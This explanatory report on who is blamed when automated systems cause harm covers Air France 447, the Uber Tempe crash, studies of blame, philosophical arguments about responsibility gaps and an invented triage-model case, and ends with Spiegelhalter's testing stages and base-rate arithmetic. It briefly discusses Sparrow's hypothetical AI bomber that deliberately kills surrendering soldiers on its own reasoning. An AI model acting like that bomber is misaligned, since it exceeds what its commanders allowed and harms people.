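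At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust, and the younger co-pilot said he had the controls. Ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed on one display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

The pilot had lost stall protection as well as the autopilot. Elish blurs the difference between the two when she writes that the autopilot normally overrules the pilot. A pilot can switch the autopilot off, but on an A330 a separate set of computers stands between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces even when a person is flying. In their usual mode, known as normal law, these computers limit the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle gets too steep, the wings stall, meaning they lose much of their lift. In normal law, the aircraft won't stall even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back. But the computers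 no longer had reliable speed readings, so they switched to alternate law, which lacks this protection.

The pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft began to climb. The other co-pilot told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose a little. After 29 seconds the left-hand display showed the correct speed again, and for a moment the aircraft was fairly steady.

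At 2:10:51 a synthetic voice started calling "stall". Pilots learn to recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the pilot flying kept raising it, with the engines at full thrust. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and then started to fall. When the captain came back to the cockpit, the aircraft was dropping by about 10,000 feet a minute, and its wings met the air at an angle of more than 40 degrees.

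The stall warning had sounded for 54 seconds when it stopped, around the time the captain returned. The angle sensors need enough airflow to work, so to prevent false alarms, the designers had made the system discard their readings whenever all the measured speeds were below 60 knots. In a stall this deep, lowering the nose, which was the correct response, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot responded to the warning by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

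The recording ends at 2:14:28. All 228 people on board died.

AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) reports that the investigators counted the iced probes and the crew's "inappropriate control inputs" among the causes. But the BEA also identified conditions that might explain the crew's errors. The cockpit screen showed messages in rapid succession, but none indicated that the computers had rejected the airspeed readings. The co-pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. When the flight-control computers lost their protections, the aircraft could also approach a stall without the pilot pulling back on the stick, so he lacked a clue that a conventional aircraft would have given him.

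The BEA found that crews on other flights who got a stall warning after losing their airspeed readings had also tended to treat it as false. The investigators therefore thought that another crew might well fail to react to the first brief warning, as Air France 447's crew did. If ordinary crews keep making a mistake, an airline and a manufacturer can foresee it. This is a strong argument against blaming the pilots for those first seconds, but a weaker one for the 54 seconds in which the warning sounded continuously.

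### Seventeen years of blame

When the BEA's report came out, American news outlets focused on the pilots. Elish quotes a CNN article that said the pilots "did not know how to react". The article mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had known about icing in the probes and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. According to the Associated Press article *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026), an AP investigation had found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002.

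In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026) explains that the judges found negligence and recognised the companies' civil liability, but saw no certain causal link between the negligence and the crash. Prosecutors had themselves asked for the charges to be dropped, but they then appealed against the acquittal. *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (Bir, 2026) reports that in November 2025 they asked the appeal court to convict.

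On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal found Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" for the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports the court's finding that Airbus had underestimated how serious the sensor problem was and had not properly informed the crews flying its aircraft. The court also found that Air France had not given its pilots suitable training or enough information. Sylvie Madec, the presiding judge, said that the lower court had ignored the chain of causes to which the pilots' actions belonged. Her court did not rule out pilot errors, but it thought the crew was unprepared for an "extremely complex failure", and Madec said that "nothing can be held against them".

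Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, less than €1,000 for each person who died. Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son and leads a Brazilian victims' association, told the Associated Press that he wanted to see executives in prison, but the court had judged only the companies.

Airbus and Air France have both appealed to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews questions of law rather than retrying the facts. A lawyer for Airbus said that the conviction had nothing to do with "justice, the law, or safety". In its statement *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus objected that the conviction contradicted the investigating judges' 2019 dismissal of the case, the prosecutors' position at the first trial and the acquittal. It did not mention that prosecutors asked for a conviction at the second trial. Air France stressed that courts had twice rejected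 its criminal liability, according to Boursorama's *Condamnées en appel pour le crash Rio-Paris*. No ruling on the appeals had been reported by early October 2026, so the conviction may not be final.

The pilots' union SNPL, a civil party in the case, welcomed the result. It said in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) that the crash could not be reduced to an isolated human error. One would expect a pilots' union to say this, but the BEA's report largely supports it.

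Another company was convicted in September 2026, when a Paris court fined Swiftair €225,000 for involuntary manslaughter over the 2014 crash of an Air Algérie flight in the Sahel, which killed all 116 people on board, as France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports. Swiftair owned the aircraft.

The Paris ruling does not refute Elish, because she did not claim that blame stays on the operator. She wrote mainly about public perceptions in the United States, not French criminal law, and she expected moral crumple zones to form early. The press coverage of 2012 fits that expectation. The inquiry took 17 years and the pilots were dead, but it shifted blame away from them, roughly as an earlier inquiry had done for the Therac-25 technicians.

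The 2023 acquittal may be weaker evidence for her than it appears. The court cleared two companies of a crime, but it did not convict the pilots of anything, and it still recognised that the companies were liable in civil law. The 2026 ruling also shows that blame can shift far away from the operator. "Solely and entirely" leaves the pilots with no share, even though the BEA counted their control inputs among the causes. The two positions are compatible if causing an accident and deserving blame for it are different things, as they were for the analyst who mislabelled the benefit claims. It is harder to say whether the pilots were so unprepared that they deserve none of the blame, and reasonable people could disagree with the court about that.

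### The safety driver in Tempe

Elish opens her article with a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver. Video from inside the car showed her looking down until just before the impact.

Within days, blame moved towards the safety driver. Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, the NTSB's preliminary report made the software look much worse. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, but the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. At 1.3 seconds before the impact, it determined that emergency braking was necessary. Uber had disabled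 emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour. It relied on the safety driver to intervene but had not designed the system to alert her. Uber's software also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking.

Aviation's three-second allowance looks generous by comparison, because it starts only once the pilot has recognised the problem. Vasquez got no signal and had to notice the danger by watching the road.

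In its final report in 2019, the NTSB said the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures, poor supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures to keep them from becoming complacent. Prosecutors decided that year that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

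Vasquez is a less sympathetic example than the pilots of Air France 447, who were at least trying to save the aircraft. Most people would blame a driver who looked at a phone, and the software didn't prevent her from looking up. The case still supports Elish's argument because only the operator faced a criminal charge, although several people's decisions had left Herzberg without protection, including the decision to switch off emergency braking without adding an alert.

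### Experiments on blame

Researchers can test whether people blame an operator for being human or for doing something worse than the machine did by inventing an accident and changing one detail at a time. It is hard to separate these two explanations using real accidents.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in primary control and the other could intervene, and the researchers varied which was human and which was a machine. When the first driver was on a safe course and the second wrongly took over, participants blamed the second driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When the first driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, participants blamed the human more than the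 machine, regardless of which had primary control.

People are willing to blame a machine when it alone is at fault. When the fault is shared, as it was in Tempe, the operator gets more of the blame. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient with defective cars, and they suggested that national safety rules might be needed instead. That goes some way beyond their evidence, because jurors hear from experts and argue for days, while the study's participants only read a short account of an accident.

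In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to imagine themselves as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the problem. In the bleed case, about 73 percent sided with the patient if the AI had found the bleed, compared with 50 percent if the AI had missed it too. The gap was smaller in the cancer case, at about 79 percent compared with 64 percent.

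It makes some sense to judge the radiologist more harshly for ignoring a correct warning. But a warning that looks obvious in court may have been one of many, most of them false. Fewer participants sided with the patient in the bleed case when they knew how often the AI raised false alarms.

When the radiologist used no AI, about 56 percent of participants sided with the patient in the bleed case, compared with 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed. That difference could be due to chance. The AI's agreement therefore gave the radiologist little or no clear protection, while its disagreement greatly weakened the defense. A radiologist who worries about being sued has a reason to follow the software's warnings, including the ones she believes are wrong.

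## Whether AI decisions can leave nobody responsible

The pilots of Air France 447 and the safety driver in Tempe took blame that belonged at least partly to other people. Some philosophers think that a learning machine can also cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and much of the philosophical writing on AI and blame since then defends or disputes his argument.

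### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts with how we ordinarily assign blame for machines. A manufacturer tells the buyer what a machine will do, usually in a manual, and from then on the buyer controls it. Someone who burns her house down with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is at fault, as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Society then bears the loss.

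Matthias thinks that learning machines will make blameless harm much more common. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers and users of a learning system may have been unable to control or foresee a particular harmful output.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame.
4. So a learning system can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame.

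The first premise matches common sense. It makes no sense to blame someone for an accident she couldn't have avoided by acting differently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out.

Matthias spends most of his article on the second premise. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights that people can't interpret, so engineers can only test it with examples. Some systems also keep learning after they are installed. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and that the manufacturer couldn't have removed the errors without removing the learning, because such a system learns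 by trial and error.

Another of Matthias's examples is less convincing. A program looks for lung cancer cells in places that have no senior pathologist, and its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, though this means more false alarms. Matthias thinks nobody can justly blame the programmer for a false alarm. That may be true, but the programmer foresaw the false alarms and chose them as the lesser evil, so if he is blameless, it's because he made a good choice.

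Matthias expects someone to object that manufacturers know how often their machines fail. He replies in a footnote that a statistic about lifts in general doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't fail, so it doesn't settle who is responsible if that lift does.

He concludes that society must either stop using such machines or find a way to live with the gap. He doesn't consider the first option realistic.

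### Sparrow's robot bomber

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, would take the first option, at least in war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not malfunctioned but acts for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who could be tried when an AI does it.

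Sparrow would blame the programmers if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people, and a machine that learns from experience may make choices that they couldn't predict. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer is a better candidate. An officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and Sparrow thinks the same reasoning applies to the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote. But the more a machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame an officer who didn't choose them.

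The remaining candidate for blame is the machine. Sparrow holds that it makes sense to blame something only if it makes sense to punish it, and that punishment requires something that can suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but the relatives of the dead would not feel that anyone had been punished for the crime. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots.

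Sparrow compares such robots to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but understand too little to deserve punishment. He believes a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the people killed in it, so he concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

Sparrow's conclusion rests on a rule about war, so it doesn't transfer directly to a bank or a hospital. His robots also have something like beliefs and values of their own, unlike a model that produces a risk score. But he adds that a similar problem arises when a person makes the final decision and relies on a machine for the facts. For example, he asks whether we can still blame a fighter pilot who decides to shoot at an aircraft because a computer wrongly marked it as hostile.

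Few people would dispute that current machines can't bear blame. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, argue that a responsible agent must be able to recognise an act as its own, which requires self-awareness, and that punishing a system without self-awareness would communicate nothing to society. A machine might still be accountable in a weaker sense. Lechterman describes Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's view that an AI system can be accountable without being responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. But people also modify a faulty lift without holding it accountable, and Verdicchio and Perin reasonably class such measures as prevention.

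### The older problem of many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a different obstacle, which she called the problem of many hands. No one person at a software company makes all the decisions about a product. Separate teams write parts of it, it depends on other companies' programs, and a failure may come from the hardware. When the product causes harm, several people may each be partly responsible, and outsiders struggle to work out who they are.

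Nissenbaum returned to the subject with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. Machine learning involves more people, because developers often start with a model that another company has trained for general use. Bias can enter with that company's data and grow when a later team picks the version with the best average score. It may be unclear whether the company should have explained the model's limits better or the later team should have checked them. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless consider tracing such harms a solvable technical challenge.

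A thorough investigation with access to every email could in principle overcome the problem of many hands, but if Matthias is right about a case, the same investigation would find that everyone had a good excuse. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Herman Veluwenkamp (2025) complains that philosophers have used one name for such different problems. He proposes separating epistemic gaps, which concern what we can find out about who is responsible, from normative gaps, which concern whether anyone is.

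The distinction matters in practice because a company gains from blurring it. The company can defend itself much better by saying "nobody could have predicted this" than by saying "we haven't established who skipped the test". Nissenbaum also warned against blaming the computer, which she compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting.

### Four gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps in responsibility that AI may create, only one of which is having nobody to blame.

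The culpability gap is the one Matthias described. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of an automated car that crashes. Its software comes from one company, its learning component from another, and its data from thousands of other drivers. The crash was avoidable, but no individual could have predicted or prevented it.

A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their actions to each other. For example, a doctor who uses software to make a diagnosis may be unable to answer when the patient asks how she knows, even if the diagnosis is correct.

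A public accountability gap affects officials, who owe the public explanations. When an agency automates its decisions, programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies, take over choices that caseworkers used to make. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the writer Virginia Eubanks, who found that contractors for American welfare systems couldn't or wouldn't explain the systems' mistakes.

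Active responsibility is the duty to prevent future harm, so it applies even before anything has gone wrong. The example here is a technology manager who sincerely believes that her convenient products benefit the public and that protecting people's privacy isn't her job.

This manager doesn't seem to belong on the same list as the car crash. She can be criticised for neglecting her duty, whereas Matthias worried that there might be nobody to criticise. But the list does show why a single remedy won't be enough. Explainable software might help the doctor answer her patient but might not have helped anyone foresee the car crash. A no-fault compensation scheme could pay the victims of the crash but leave the manager's attitude unchanged.

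### A patient missing from the data

An invented case helps test the replies to Matthias. A company trains a model to rank emergency patients by urgency, using records from three large hospitals. Those hospitals send women who have recently given birth straight to a maternity unit, so the records include no such patients.

A smaller hospital without such a unit buys the model. One evening a woman who gave birth nine days ago arrives with a bad headache and moderately high blood pressure. Most adults with these symptoms can safely wait, but in a new mother they can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a disorder that can cause seizures. The model gives her a low priority, and three hours later she has a seizure that leaves her with brain damage.

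The model has no field for recent childbirth. According to the American Philosophical Association's blog (2023), a computer can process only the kinds of data it is equipped to receive, so telling the receptionist about the baby would not have changed the woman's score. A nurse could have moved the woman up the queue, and the nurse risks becoming a moral crumple zone if the hospital looks no further than her.

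The case has two versions. In the careless version, the company's engineers know which patients are missing and mention it deep in the technical manual, which nobody at the hospital reads. The hospital switches the model on without a trial. In the careful version, the engineers ask the three hospitals about gaps in their records, but nobody thinks to mention the maternity unit. The smaller hospital runs the model alongside its nurses for six months. The model does better than they do, and by chance no new mother with these symptoms comes in.

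### Somebody should have checked

The most direct reply to Matthias is that someone was negligent. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer (2017), in *Technologically blurred accountability?*, argue that our everyday ideas of responsibility are robust enough to deal with new technology. If you release a machine knowing you can't predict what it will do, others can already blame you for that choice. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept this much, and hold that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road when she knows nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour.

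This works well for the careless version. The hospital's medical director didn't know this particular woman would come in, but she knew her emergency department treated new mothers, and she could have learned that the model's data included none. The company knew about the limitation and could have put it on the first page of the manual.

Matthias answers that a lift manufacturer might be to blame for selling lifts without a proper warning, but that this is different from being to blame for what one lift did. Similarly, the director might be to blame for buying the model carelessly but not for the seizure, since another hospital could have bought it just as carelessly and been lucky.

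But we don't usually reason like that. We blame a drunk driver for killing a child even though he couldn't have known the child would be in the road, and even though another drunk driver gets home safely. Philosophers call this problem moral luck and argue about whether such blame is fair, but the question is much older than learning machines and isn't specific to them.

Johannes Himmelreich (2019) focuses more on control. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, he rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and suggests that people can be responsible because they are in command. The medical director is in a similar position, since she decides whether the model runs. That gives her some control even in the careful version, but she lacks foresight there, and the first premise requires both.

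So the charge of negligence fails in the careful version, but cases like it may soon become rare. Cooper and colleagues point out that programmers treated certain bugs as inevitable until better tools and habits made them look like sloppy work. The same has probably happened with patient groups missing from the data. In 2004 a buyer might have been excused for not asking which groups were missing, but a competent hospital should now have that question on its checklist. The hospital could even object that the engineers in the careful version should have compared the training records with national birth statistics.

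Sparrow could accept nearly all of this, because he made an exception for negligence from the start. His argument concerns harm that occurs even when everyone has been careful.

### Accidents without AI

Others accept that some harm remains but deny that it is special. In a 2016 reply to Sparrow, discussed by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare such machines with bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses although its builders took every reasonable precaution, and we accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller argue that we should build robots to fail as rarely as is technically feasible and share the remaining risk fairly.

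Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges people who worry about these gaps to say more precisely when one occurs and why it would be bad. The triage case makes that challenge difficult to meet. Suppose a committee of doctors had drawn up a paper chart from the same three hospitals' records. The chart would have had no line for recent childbirth either, and the woman would have waited just as long. If we'd call that an accident, it's hard to see why using a model should make it a responsibility gap.

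In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues instead that responsibility is a flexible practice that we can extend to new kinds of entity. The hospital can respond to the model's failure by investigating it, correcting it or refusing to rely on it again, which is some of what we do with people who fail us. This seems true, but it won't satisfy the woman's family, who are unlikely to care whether the hospital holds the software responsible.

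Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have a better objection to the bridge comparison. Engineers know from long experience what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people disagree about what it means for a triage model, so saying that nobody is to blame if everyone met the standard doesn't help much. They also distrust letting experts alone set the threshold. Courts used to judge doctors accused of negligence by what other doctors thought acceptable, but they have moved away from relying on that alone because a profession can be biased or protect its own interests.

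A model can also repeat a mistake more widely than the paper chart, because a company might sell the same model to a hundred hospitals. The first seizure might be an accident, but a second is much harder to excuse if nobody has a system for reporting the first to the other 99 hospitals.

### Volunteers

Perhaps somebody could agree to be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for military robots in advance. They call this a "blank check" because the person doesn't know what she will have to answer for.

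The idea has some appeal for the hospital, because a medical director who had to sign such a cheque before the model went live would probably read the manual first. But in the careful version she has done everything anyone could ask. If the hospital then punishes her for the seizure, it punishes someone who did nothing wrong. Her earlier consent doesn't change that, just as a mother can't go to prison in her son's place by offering to.

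Maximilian Kiener (2022) rejects the blank cheque in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* and makes a more modest proposal. He argues that even after AI has caused harm, people can voluntarily make themselves answerable for it, rather than liable to blame and punishment. The director could tell the family that she will answer for what happened. She would then owe them an explanation, presumably an apology, and an account of what the hospital will change.

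That is worth a great deal to a family, and probably more than they would get from a defendant following a lawyer's advice. It closes the gap in moral accountability but, as Kiener intends, leaves the culpability gap open, since he assumes for the sake of argument that nobody was to blame. It also depends on someone volunteering, and a director who fears a lawsuit may not.

### The hospital and the company

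Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares AI systems with organisations, which also pursue goals without being human. Many philosophers accept that an organisation can be responsible for what it does, beyond the responsibility of its members. List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to act as moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers liability to another party.

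In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues against Sparrow that we can determine who is responsible for an autonomous weapon by looking at the whole military chain of command.

In the careless version, the receptionists know that new mothers come to the emergency department, and the engineers know that the model's data contains none, but nobody knows both facts. A hospital can connect such facts by requiring the supplier to list the groups missing from the data and having a member of staff compare the list with the hospital's own patients. If it has no such procedure, the hospital is at fault even if every employee followed their job description. French judges reasoned somewhat like this when they convicted Air France over its pilots' training.

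But organisations are awkward to blame. They have "no soul to blame and no body to kick", a phrase Santoni de Sio and Mecacci borrow from the philosopher Peter Asaro. Fining a public hospital takes money from its future patients. And in the careful version the hospital had good procedures, so looking to the organisation instead of the individual doesn't identify a culprit.

In the careless version, several people may be at fault. That fits Kiener's later view, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. He argues that many people are responsible for the harm and that the difficulty is dealing with so many of them. This sounds close to Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, and it describes how hospitals buy software more realistically than the idea of a responsibility gap does. It is less convincing for the careful version, unless being responsible requires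 much less than being at fault.

### A gap in control

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that there are no responsibility gaps. Either a harm is blameless, in which case no blame is missing, or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators deserve indirect blame for it. They think that looking for someone to blame misses the real danger, which is that a machine may carry more risk than is morally acceptable because it doesn't control its behaviour well enough. They call this a control gap.

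For the hospital, the question then becomes whether the model was safe enough for new mothers, rather than who caused the seizure. Neither version was safe enough. The hospital should stop using the model for new mothers until the company adds a field for recent childbirth and trains it on suitable records. The hospital can do this without anyone proving a fault, and a good safety inspector could have demanded it before the woman arrived.

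This is very good advice, but whether it answers Matthias depends partly on how "gap" is defined. He would agree that nobody is to blame for the harm in the careful version, since that was his conclusion. He calls it a gap because he thinks something has gone wrong when society has nobody to hold responsible, whereas Hindriks and Veluwenkamp see only a misfortune.

### Wanting someone to punish

John Danaher gives one reason to think blameless harm could still cause trouble. In *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), he argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves punishment, and that robots will increasingly cause harm for which nobody deserves it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take up his warning that this could encourage people to find a scapegoat. In the careful version of the triage case, the scapegoat would probably be the nurse.

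This is a claim about psychology, and it could be true even if every philosopher agreed that the seizure was an accident. It doesn't follow that we should give people someone to blame. Explaining what happened might make them less likely to demand it.

Danaher later argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps may be welcome when every option involves a serious moral loss. If two patients need the last intensive care bed, a doctor who picks one may feel guilty about the other for the rest of her life. Letting a machine choose may spare her some of that burden.

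This view has something humane in it, but it has limits. People still have to tell the machine whether to favour the younger patient or the sicker one, so the burden may only move to a committee. The new mother's case also isn't tragic in Danaher's sense, because the hospital had a right answer, which was to see her at once. A policy of welcoming responsibility gaps shouldn't cover plain mistakes.

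### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would rather design systems so that responsibility gaps don't arise. They rely on the idea of meaningful human control, which began in debates about autonomous weapons and which Santoni de Sio developed philosophically with Jeroen van den Hoven. Meaningful human control requires more than being able to press a stop button. A system is under such control if it meets two conditions, known as tracking and tracing.

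Tracking means that the system responds to the reasons that matter to the relevant people and to the relevant facts. The "system" includes the staff and rules as well as the software, so the software doesn't have to do all the responding. The triage model can't take account of childbirth, but the hospital could still meet the condition if a nurse asked every woman whether she had recently had a baby and sent any who said yes to a doctor. In the invented case, no part of the system responded to the fact that mattered most.

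Tracing means that for each relevant action of the system, at least one person understands what the system can and can't do, is aware of her moral role, and is able to fulfil it. In the careless version, the engineers understood the limitation but had no role in the emergency department, while the medical director had a role there but didn't understand the limitation. The engineers' knowledge and the director's authority don't together satisfy the condition, because the same person has to have both.

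The two conditions also widen the search for responsible people. In the Tempe case, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci look beyond the safety driver to Uber, which wanted to test unfinished technology on public roads, and the Arizona authorities, who allowed the tests because they wanted to attract technology firms. These aims shaped what the car did, so the people who held them owe an explanation and perhaps deserve some blame.

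This is a good specification for a hospital that is about to buy a model, but how it applies after a failure is less clear. If nobody met the tracing condition, then nobody could fairly take the blame, and we have to ask who set things up that way, which leads back to negligence. Tracing is also hard. A model with thousands of inputs may fail in ways its own designers don't understand, and then the hospital has to either do without it or accept that "sufficient" knowledge means knowing roughly where the model is unreliable.

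### The premise that carries the dispute

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to blame a triage model, so the third premise is fairly secure for now, but the first is more open to dispute. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Ann-Katrien Oimann and Fabio Tollon (2025) argue that the disagreement about gaps repeats older disagreements about responsibility itself, including how much weight to give reactions such as resentment. The first premise looks right if being responsible means deserving punishment, but if it can mean owing someone an answer, Kiener's director can be responsible for a harm she neither controlled nor foresaw.

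Most of the dispute over the second premise is about what a person has to be able to foresee. Matthias requires her to foresee the particular output. By that standard, the careless hospital is not to blame for the seizure, and the drunk driver is not to blame for the child's death, which is very hard to accept. If she only has to foresee the kind of failure, the premise is false wherever a competent buyer would have asked which patients were missing. The premise stays true in the careful version, but there the model's failure looks much like the collapse of a well-built bridge. People still have to settle how much checking a hospital owes its patients before it starts using the model.

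## What makes an algorithm's decision worth trusting

In *Should We Trust Algorithms?*, Spiegelhalter (2020) again distinguishes claims made about an algorithm from claims made by it. Either kind can be true without the other. A triage model that is right about 95 percent of patients is still wrong about one in 20, and a model whose test results were reported dishonestly may still be right about a particular patient.

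### Four phases of testing

Spiegelhalter proposes testing algorithms in stages, much as drug companies test new drugs. The companies first test a drug for safety on a few people, then look for signs that it works, then compare it with the existing treatment in a randomised trial. They keep watching for side effects after the drug goes on sale. For algorithms, the stages would be digital testing, laboratory testing, field testing and monitoring in routine use.

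Digital testing means running the algorithm on stored cases with recorded outcomes. Spiegelhalter demonstrates it with data on 1,309 Titanic passengers. He built several models on a random 70 percent of the passengers and used them to predict who survived among the rest. A simple decision tree got 80.6 percent right and a neural network 79.4 percent. Predicting that everybody died would have got 63.9 percent right. The tree's lead might have been luck, so he redrew the test passengers at random thousands of times, and the tree came first in only 63 percent of the draws. Digital testing takes little effort and filters out bad models, but it can't show that a model would work on another ship or how people would use its predictions.

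Laboratory testing compares the algorithm with people on test cases. In the 1970s, judges who evaluated Mycin, an early medical program, found more than 30 percent of its judgements unacceptable, but they said the same of the clinicians'. Without that comparison, Mycin would have looked much worse than it was. But such comparisons are easy to get wrong. In June 2018 the company Babylon published studies of its diagnostic system, and critics in the *Lancet* replied that the studies had used selected cases and no statistical testing, and that one doctor's poor performance had influenced the results.

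Field testing is a controlled trial of what happens when people use the algorithm at work. Spiegelhalter's example is a 29-month trial of a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. The researchers randomly assigned 40 junior doctors to work as usual, to fill in a structured form, or to use the form and the computer, with or without feedback on their performance. The program was right only 64 percent of the time, and fewer than half of its appendicitis diagnoses were correct. Doctors used it for about half of their patients, and it very rarely corrected a wrong first diagnosis. Yet among patients whose pain had no specific cause, hospital admissions and operations fell by more than 45 percent.

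Spiegelhalter thinks the forms and the computer encouraged junior doctors to commit to a diagnosis. So a field trial can show that introducing an algorithm helped patients, but not that the algorithm's answers were the reason. A hospital that had skipped the digital tests might have concluded that the program made good diagnoses.

Monitoring can catch problems that are too rare to show up in a trial. The careful hospital's six-month trial of its triage model, for example, did not reveal the danger to new mothers. A hospital that keeps recording near misses would eventually find the problem, though possibly only after a patient had been hurt. Monitoring also has no control group, so if results get worse, the cause may be the model or something else that changed at the same time.

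### A hundred thousand benefit claims

Suppose that 100,000 people claim a benefit and 1 percent of the claims are fraudulent. A department tests a tool and reports that it flags 90 percent of fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and leaves 95 percent of honest claims unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
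| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags, about 15 percent, are right. Both of the department's figures are true, but honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 99 to 1, so a small error rate among honest people produces far more flags than a high detection rate among fraudsters.

The tool's accuracy, the share of all claims it classifies correctly, is about 95 percent, which is lower than the 99 percent that a tool would achieve by never flagging anybody.

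This tool is very useful to an investigator. She would find one fraud in every hundred files if she opened them at random, and she finds about 15 with the tool. But she should still expect five out of six people she investigates to be honest.

An official who remembers the 95 percent figure may assume that a flagged claimant is 95 percent likely to be a fraudster, when she is 85 percent likely to be honest. If a flag only means that someone reads the claimant's file, 4,950 honest people face a delay and perhaps an awkward interview. If it stops payments, they lose their income so that the department can catch 900 dishonest claimants. The tool's test results are the same in both cases, so the department can't use them to decide which of these consequences is acceptable.

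The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common fraud is among the claims tested. If 10 percent of claims were fraudulent, about two thirds of the same tool's flags would be correct. A supplier who tested it on a sample that was half fraud could truthfully advertise that 95 percent of its flags were correct. Buyers should ask how common fraud was in the test sample.

### Probabilities and groups

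Many tools give a probability instead of a flag. The probabilities are calibrated if they match how often fraud occurs, so that about 15 percent of claims rated at 15 percent turn out to be fraudulent. Calibration isn't enough by itself. If 1 percent of claims are fraudulent, a tool that gave every claim a 1 percent chance of fraud would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which claims to investigate.

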